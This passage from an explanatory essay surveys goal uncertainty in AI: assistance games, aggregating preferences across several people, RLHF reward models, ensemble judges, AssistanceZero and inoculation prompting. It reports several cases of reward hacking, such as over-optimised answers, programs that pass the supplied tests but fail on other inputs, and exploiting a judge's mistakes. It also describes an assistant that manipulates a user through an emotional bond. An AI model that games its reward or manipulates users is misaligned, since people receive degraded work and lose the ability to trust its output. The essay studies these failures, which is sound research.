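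Asking permission is only a partial safeguard. Spizzirri imagines an assistant that always gets its user's consent, but has also built an emotional bond with her because trusting users are easier to help. She now agrees to things she would otherwise have refused. The designers defined consent as explicit approval, which made sense before such relationships existed but does not cover this case.

### People who disagree

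Most decisions affect more than one person. Russell notes that researchers have extended assistance games to several people, but he lists the main difficulties as open problems. They include how to handle people who want to harm others or to be better off than their neighbours, and how to compare how strongly different people hold their preferences.

Suppose two neighbours share a garden. Anna scores flowers 8 and a hedge 2, while Ben scores flowers 3 and the hedge 7. Adding up their scores favours flowers by 11 to 9. If Ben's scores are doubled, he still ranks the options the same way, but the hedge now wins by 16 to 14. The scale of each person's reward function can therefore decide the outcome, but their separate choices do not reveal it. A machine serving only one person does not need to learn the scale, because it makes no difference to which policies are best.

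Disagreement between people also affects what a robot can learn from an order to stop. If Ben tells a robot to stop planting flowers, his order is good evidence that he dislikes the plan but little evidence about what Anna wants. A robot that serves both of them needs a rule about whose orders count, which uncertainty about their preferences does not provide.

### What survives without a single utility function

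The case against fixed objectives still holds when a person has no complete utility function, and it is in one respect stronger, because nobody can write down a function that does not exist. A robot rewarded only for low maintenance would pave the garden. The woman would be worse off in both quiet and fun, so she can object without having a rate of exchange between them.

The robot also still has some reason to ask her what she wants. If it does not know that she cares about her garden at all, her answer can stop it from paving the garden over. But no answer will turn the choice between garden and playground into a matter of fact that the robot can learn and then handle alone. She may have to make that choice herself, even when the robot has nothing more to discover. The usual reason for leaving the decision to her, that her answer reveals a hidden number, then no longer applies, so the robot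 needs another one.

The calculations are affected most. Averaging over possible objectives treats the columns of the garden table as competing guesses about one scale, weighted by probability. If both columns describe things she really values, the weights can't be the probabilities that each guess is correct. Worst-case planning has a similar problem because it needs a common scale to compare a low score for quiet with a low score for fun. Ruling out plans that are worse than another plan in every respect needs no common scale, but it often leaves several plans to choose from.

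A designer can still use a single utility function as an approximation, as economists often do. This is likely to work best in tasks where people's values seldom conflict, such as choosing a route that avoids lava. Where values do conflict, the robot should be able to represent the possibility that a person cannot compare the options. Otherwise, it may treat her hesitation as an error and decide for her.

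## How far present AI systems are unsure of their goals

Most AI assistants today are language models, and their usual training does little to represent uncertainty about what people want. A model first learns to predict text and then to imitate good answers. Next, in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a second model, the *reward model*, to these comparisons. The reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a single number, r(x, y). For coding and mathematics, an automatic check such as a set of tests often supplies the number instead.

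Training then adjusts the language model to raise its average score, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model, KL measures how much their answers differ, and λ is the weight of the penalty. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) starts from the known solution, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(r/λ) and rescales. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, the reward model scores them r = 2 and r = 3, and λ is 1. The trained model will give the second answer 73% of the time, whether its score is based on thousands of similar comparisons or is a wild guess.

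Some of the doubt disappears before this stage. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual way of fitting a reward model gives a 51% preference and a 99% preference the same label.

A system that can learn nothing more loses nothing by acting on the average of the rewards it considers possible. A single score would therefore do no harm if it were a correct average. But reward models are least reliable on unusual answers, and training favours whatever scores highly. Suppose a model writes 32 equally good answers, and each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring answer will be overrated by about 2.1 points on average, compared with about 1.0 if there are only four answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this over-optimisation, in which the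 score keeps improving during training while the quality of the answers eventually falls, much as the king's gold rose while his utility fell.

A common training method, GRPO, can make this worse. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and training reinforces each one according to how far its score is above the group's average. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user wants a brief, practical tip. A good answer scores 8, and a long one full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20, because the reward model has no way to indicate that its score for such an answer is uncertain. The group's average is 9, so training slightly discourages the good answer and strongly encourages the bad one.

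### Keeping the doubt during training

Researchers have tried to preserve the reward model's uncertainty in several ways. The most common is an *ensemble*, a group of reward models whose disagreement serves as a measure of doubt. Developers can train on the group's average score, on its lowest score, or on the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Hahami and colleagues show that all three are limits or approximations of one formula:

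r̃ = −λ log E[exp(−r/λ)]

E is the average over the ensemble. The formula gives the worst average score that an imaginary opponent could produce by shifting weight towards the pessimistic members, if the opponent is penalized for each shift. When λ is large, the penalty is large and r̃ is close to the plain average. When λ is near zero, r̃ is close to the lowest score in the ensemble, as in worst-case planning.

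Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 4 and the other two score it 0. The average is 3.2 and the lowest score is 0.

| λ | Formula | Average minus variance/(2λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.06 | 3.06 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.78 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | −3.91 |

The variance penalty is a good approximation when λ is large. At λ = 0.2, it gives the answer a lower score than any member of the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues also treat the reward as an unknown in a Bayesian calculation and derive a version with the signs reversed. With λ = 1, the answer's score under this version is 3.78, which is above the average, so training favours an answer more when its reward is uncertain. As with the garden robot, caution has to come from the decision rule.

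A *Bayesian reward model* keeps a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single best setting. According to the survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), the main advantage is that the spread of this distribution can serve directly as a penalty in training. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) goes further and treats the reward itself as a hidden quantity, which the reward model infers from a few demonstrations at the time of use. This is similar to inverse reward design (IRD), although the uncertainty is in the reward model, not in the assistant that learns from it.

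Other methods penalise answers that lie far from the reward model's training data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that a language model in training produces more and more answers of a kind the reward model has never seen, and the reward model may score them too highly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty for unfamiliarity from each answer's score before choosing the best of several. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead retrains the reward model to give low scores to whatever the language model currently produces.

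The evidence that these methods work is uneven. Pan and colleagues' reward model predicts a range for each score, and answers with wider ranges have less influence on training. On one set of rated answers, the model's predictions explained 54% of the variation in people's ratings for the half it was most confident about, compared with 36% for a standard reward model on a random half. The best rival method reached 53%, so most of the gain comes from having any good measure of confidence. These tests measured only how well the reward model predicted ratings, and Pan and colleagues leave a broader evaluation of language models trained this way to later work. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports results from training, with 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking, but in small grid worlds.

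All the training methods convert uncertainty about the reward into a single cautious score, and the language model learns from that score the same way it would have learned from the original. This may make the model less likely to exploit the reward model's mistakes, but it gives the model no reason to ask anyone a question, just as the worst-case planner in Lavaland had no reason to ask about lava.

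### When every judge makes the same mistake

An ensemble of reward models reveals a scoring error only if its members disagree about the score. If three models each score an answer 7, their disagreement is zero whether the answer deserves 7 or 4.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in general in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. They write each judge's score as the answer's true quality plus that judge's error. Adding an arbitrary amount h to an answer's quality and subtracting h from every judge's error leaves every score unchanged. So no calculation that uses only the scores can detect an error that all the judges share. Averaging the scores does not remove the shared error, and a language model in training can keep exploiting it.

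Shared errors also limit how much extra judges help. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, then J judges are worth only this many independent ones:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four judges were worth only about 1.5 independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.56 between them. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth only 1.8. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a similar result about training. As an ensemble of reward models grows, the trained language model approaches the one that the average reward model would produce. This is the model people wanted unless the reward models share a bias, in which case adding more of them reliably leads to the wrong model.

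Ensembles still help a little. Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and had judges choose the best. An ensemble of five judges picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems, compared with about 7% for a single judge. For about 37% of the problems, at least one of the 32 answers was correct. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the judges' scores did reliably better than a plain average.

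Ensemble members often share errors because developers build them from the same base model and similar data. If none of the data mentions lava, every member may make the same guess about it, and the ensemble will look confident. IRD would still represent uncertainty about lava, because it keeps every reward function that fits the designer's choice instead of relying on disagreement among a few trained models. It can do this only because its set of reward functions is simple enough to list or sample.

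Detecting a shared error requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a person's judgment or a proof checker. Another language model may not be enough. Afrin and Shihab compared the rankings of two outside judges from different model families and found a moderate positive correlation on mathematics (0.42) and a slight negative one on open-ended questions (−0.21). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking the finished system against fresh human judgments, among other tests.

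### An assistant that does not know which house to build

A more direct approach is to train the assistant itself in an assistance game. Until recently, researchers had solved such games only with about 20 possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) solved one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Russell and Dragan, who helped invent the assistance game, worked on the project.

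In their game, a human and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game about placing blocks. Only the human can see the plan, so the assistant has to infer it from what the human does. Both players gain 1 point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose 1 for each mistake.

A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, failed at this. An assistant that does not know the plan makes many mistakes early in training, so PPO mainly learned that placing blocks loses points, and its assistant built almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues concluded that learning to guess the goal and learning to act on the guess were too hard to combine. Their own method separates them. A neural network looks at everything that has happened so far and predicts four things:

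- the probability of each type of block at each position in the plan
- the human's next action
- which of the assistant's actions are promising
- how many points the players will earn from here on

A search procedure adapted from the chess and Go program AlphaZero then tries out possible sequences of moves. It scores each move by its average reward over the plans the network considers possible, not by its reward in the worst case.

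Training also needs a simulated human. Simulated players that built as efficiently as possible predicted real people poorly and generally produced worse assistants. The best simulations combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded games played by five people.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the result with an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, which corresponds to the stage before RLHF in a language model's training. With a simulated human, the results were:

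| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the human | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained by imitation | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built houses with each assistant, with a human expert, and alone. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it worked out the right height and removed the rest of them.

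The AssistanceZero study is the strongest evidence so far that a machine can hold a belief about a complicated goal and help people better because of it. It did not include a full RLHF assistant, because people would find it hard to judge a single step such as moving left. The study also avoids the difficulties that worry critics of goal uncertainty. AssistanceZero is unsure which house to build but certain that its goal is a house. The test houses were new but came from the same collection as the training houses, so the prior was about right, and every plan had an exact score.

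Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in the same way. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions and less reason to deceive the user, because fooling the user would not fool the judge. But the judge would still be a proxy, and an assistant trained against it could learn to exploit its mistakes.

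### Goals that one action can reveal

Some assistance games are much easier to solve because the human can reveal her goal in a single move. For example, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building one of two shapes. They have already stacked two blocks, and each will add one more. Shape 1 needs both new blocks at the side, while Shape 2 needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

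Suppose the person wants shape 1, but the robot gives it a prior probability of only 0.2. She puts her block at the side. A robot that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes she ignores its presence. Someone who wanted shape 1 would always start at the side, while someone who wanted shape 2 would do so half the time. The probability of shape 1 therefore rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3. Shape 2 is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top. Starting on top herself would also have spoiled shape 1, so she cannot get the shape she wants with either first move.

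A robot that expects her to teach reasons instead that someone who wanted shape 2 would have started on top, because that move could not be mistaken for a sign of shape 1. A block at the side must therefore mean shape 1, whatever the robot believed before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives the best possible pair of strategies whenever each goal has its own signal and signalling loses no points. The calculation is then about as quick as planning for a known goal.

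The method depends on the person knowing the convention. If she wants shape 2 and starts at the side half the time without thinking about the robot, the robot will build the wrong shape in those cases. With the same prior, it would then fail 40% of the time, compared with 20% for the ordinary robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot at least responds to what the person does, so she can always steer it. Someone who learned the convention after a few failures would get every shape she wanted, which is impossible with the ordinary robot. Their tests were calculations without human participants, so they did not measure how quickly people would learn it.

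### When language models ask

A language model that treated an instruction as evidence of what the user wants would sometimes ask a question before acting. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF discourages such questions, because it rewards each answer for how highly people rate it, without regard to its effect on the rest of the conversation.

Measurements of small models fit this argument. *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-8B, an open model, in conversations about creative writing. The study sorted the model's turns into those that offered several options or asked a question and those that delivered one finished piece. In 91% of runs of three turns, the model delivered a finished piece every time, even though the simulated users were vague about what they wanted. Leading assistants are much larger and may behave differently.

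Kim and colleagues also found that clarifying questions are of limited use when users don't yet know what they want. Someone who wants a poem about an animal may not have realized that she wants one about a cat. Asking her which animal does not help, but showing her a poem about a dog might. Kim and colleagues built simulated users whose wishes form a tree, from "an animal" to "a pet" to "a cat", and who can ask only for wishes they have already discovered. They then trained language models with a reward of 1 point for each wish a reply helped the user discover, minus up to 1 point for length.

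The trained version of Qwen3-8B scored 45.2 for discovery on creative writing, compared with 35.2 for the original and 39.0 for the original with instructions to help users explore. The same instructions made Llama-3.1-8B worse, because it mostly asked questions that the simulated users could not answer. In a study with 75 people, 84% of those who used a trained model rated the conversation at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original. This is a difference of one person, since each model had about 25 users. Users of the trained model also finished sooner.

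This work departs from the assistance game, in which the human knows θ from the start. If a user forms her wishes by looking at what the assistant offers, the assistant influences what she ends up wanting. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem in their simulations by fixing the tree of wishes in advance.

### What a user means and what a model is for

The leading developers want their models to look beyond the literal request. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices without necessarily fixing them. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI also directs its models to consider the intention behind a request and to weigh the value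 of a clarifying question against the trouble it causes.

Both companies also want their models to accept correction, but neither relies on goal uncertainty to achieve this. Anthropic wants Claude to be free to object to legitimate human oversight but not to undermine it, because imperfect training may have given Claude bad values that nobody has noticed. This gives Anthropic a reason to be unsure of Claude's goals, but the company does not want Claude's acceptance of oversight to depend on Claude doubting its own judgment. OpenAI rules out any goal, such as avoiding shutdown, that does not follow from the model's instructions.

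Deference of this kind resembles the proposal to make deference a goal in its own right. It has an advantage over Russell's approach, because a model that had learned everything about its users would still have a reason to accept correction. But these documents describe the developers' aims, and the model's behaviour depends on how well training achieves them.

A language model can be unsure what a user means without being unsure of its own final goals. It may ask whether a report should be long or short, and still have learned in training to produce whatever earns a high score. Goal uncertainty in Russell's sense would require the model to treat the score as fallible evidence of what people want, and standard training gives it no reason to do so.

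The two kinds of uncertainty can overlap. A model unsure of its task would also be unsure of its goal if the possible tasks included everything a person might care about. AssistanceZero's range of tasks covers only houses. A language model encodes far more about human wishes, but nobody has shown that a deployed model maintains a probability distribution over possible final goals and uses it to choose its actions.

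### Telling a model that its reward is flawed

One training method, *inoculation prompting*, does give the model some information about where its reward goes wrong. Developers add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, give the example of training data in which some programs pass the supplied tests but fail on other inputs. If the prompts ask for such programs, the model learns to write them when asked, and it is less likely to cheat when a later user asks for ordinary code. The method reduced unwanted behaviour in all four settings tested, with little loss of useful skills.

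*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) attributes this to "explaining away", in which training changes a model only as far as its existing behaviour falls short of what the reward favours. Suppose a flawed reward favours a model that cheats on 60% of tasks. If the model now cheats on 5%, its tendency to cheat has to grow twelvefold. If it is prompted to cheat and already does so half the time, the tendency has to grow only 1.2-fold, so training has much less to change. This fits another finding by Wichers and colleagues, that prompts work better when they strongly bring out the unwanted behaviour before training.

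According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic has used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The paper cites evidence that the method only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning, and other work that attributes part of the effect to training with any fixed prompt, whatever the prompt means.

Inoculation prompting loosely resembles IRD. In both, what the system should conclude from a reward depends on the circumstances in which the reward arose. A robot that uses IRD does not treat a weight of 0 for lava as proof that lava is harmless, because the training map had no lava. Similarly, when an inoculated model is rewarded for cheating, it does not learn to cheat in general, because the prompt included an instruction to cheat.

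IRD is useful because it doesn't require Alice to have thought of lava. Inoculation, however, works only for a fault that developers can already describe. It also doesn't make the model less certain about anything else, so the model has no new reason to be careful in unfamiliar situations or to ask for help.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) comes a little closer to IRD. Its method labels the training data with the kind of evaluation that produced each score, so that the model can learn how a weak evaluation relates to what people want and perhaps apply that to a stronger evaluation. The published experiments are two small trials, meant only to show that such labels can steer a model's behaviour.
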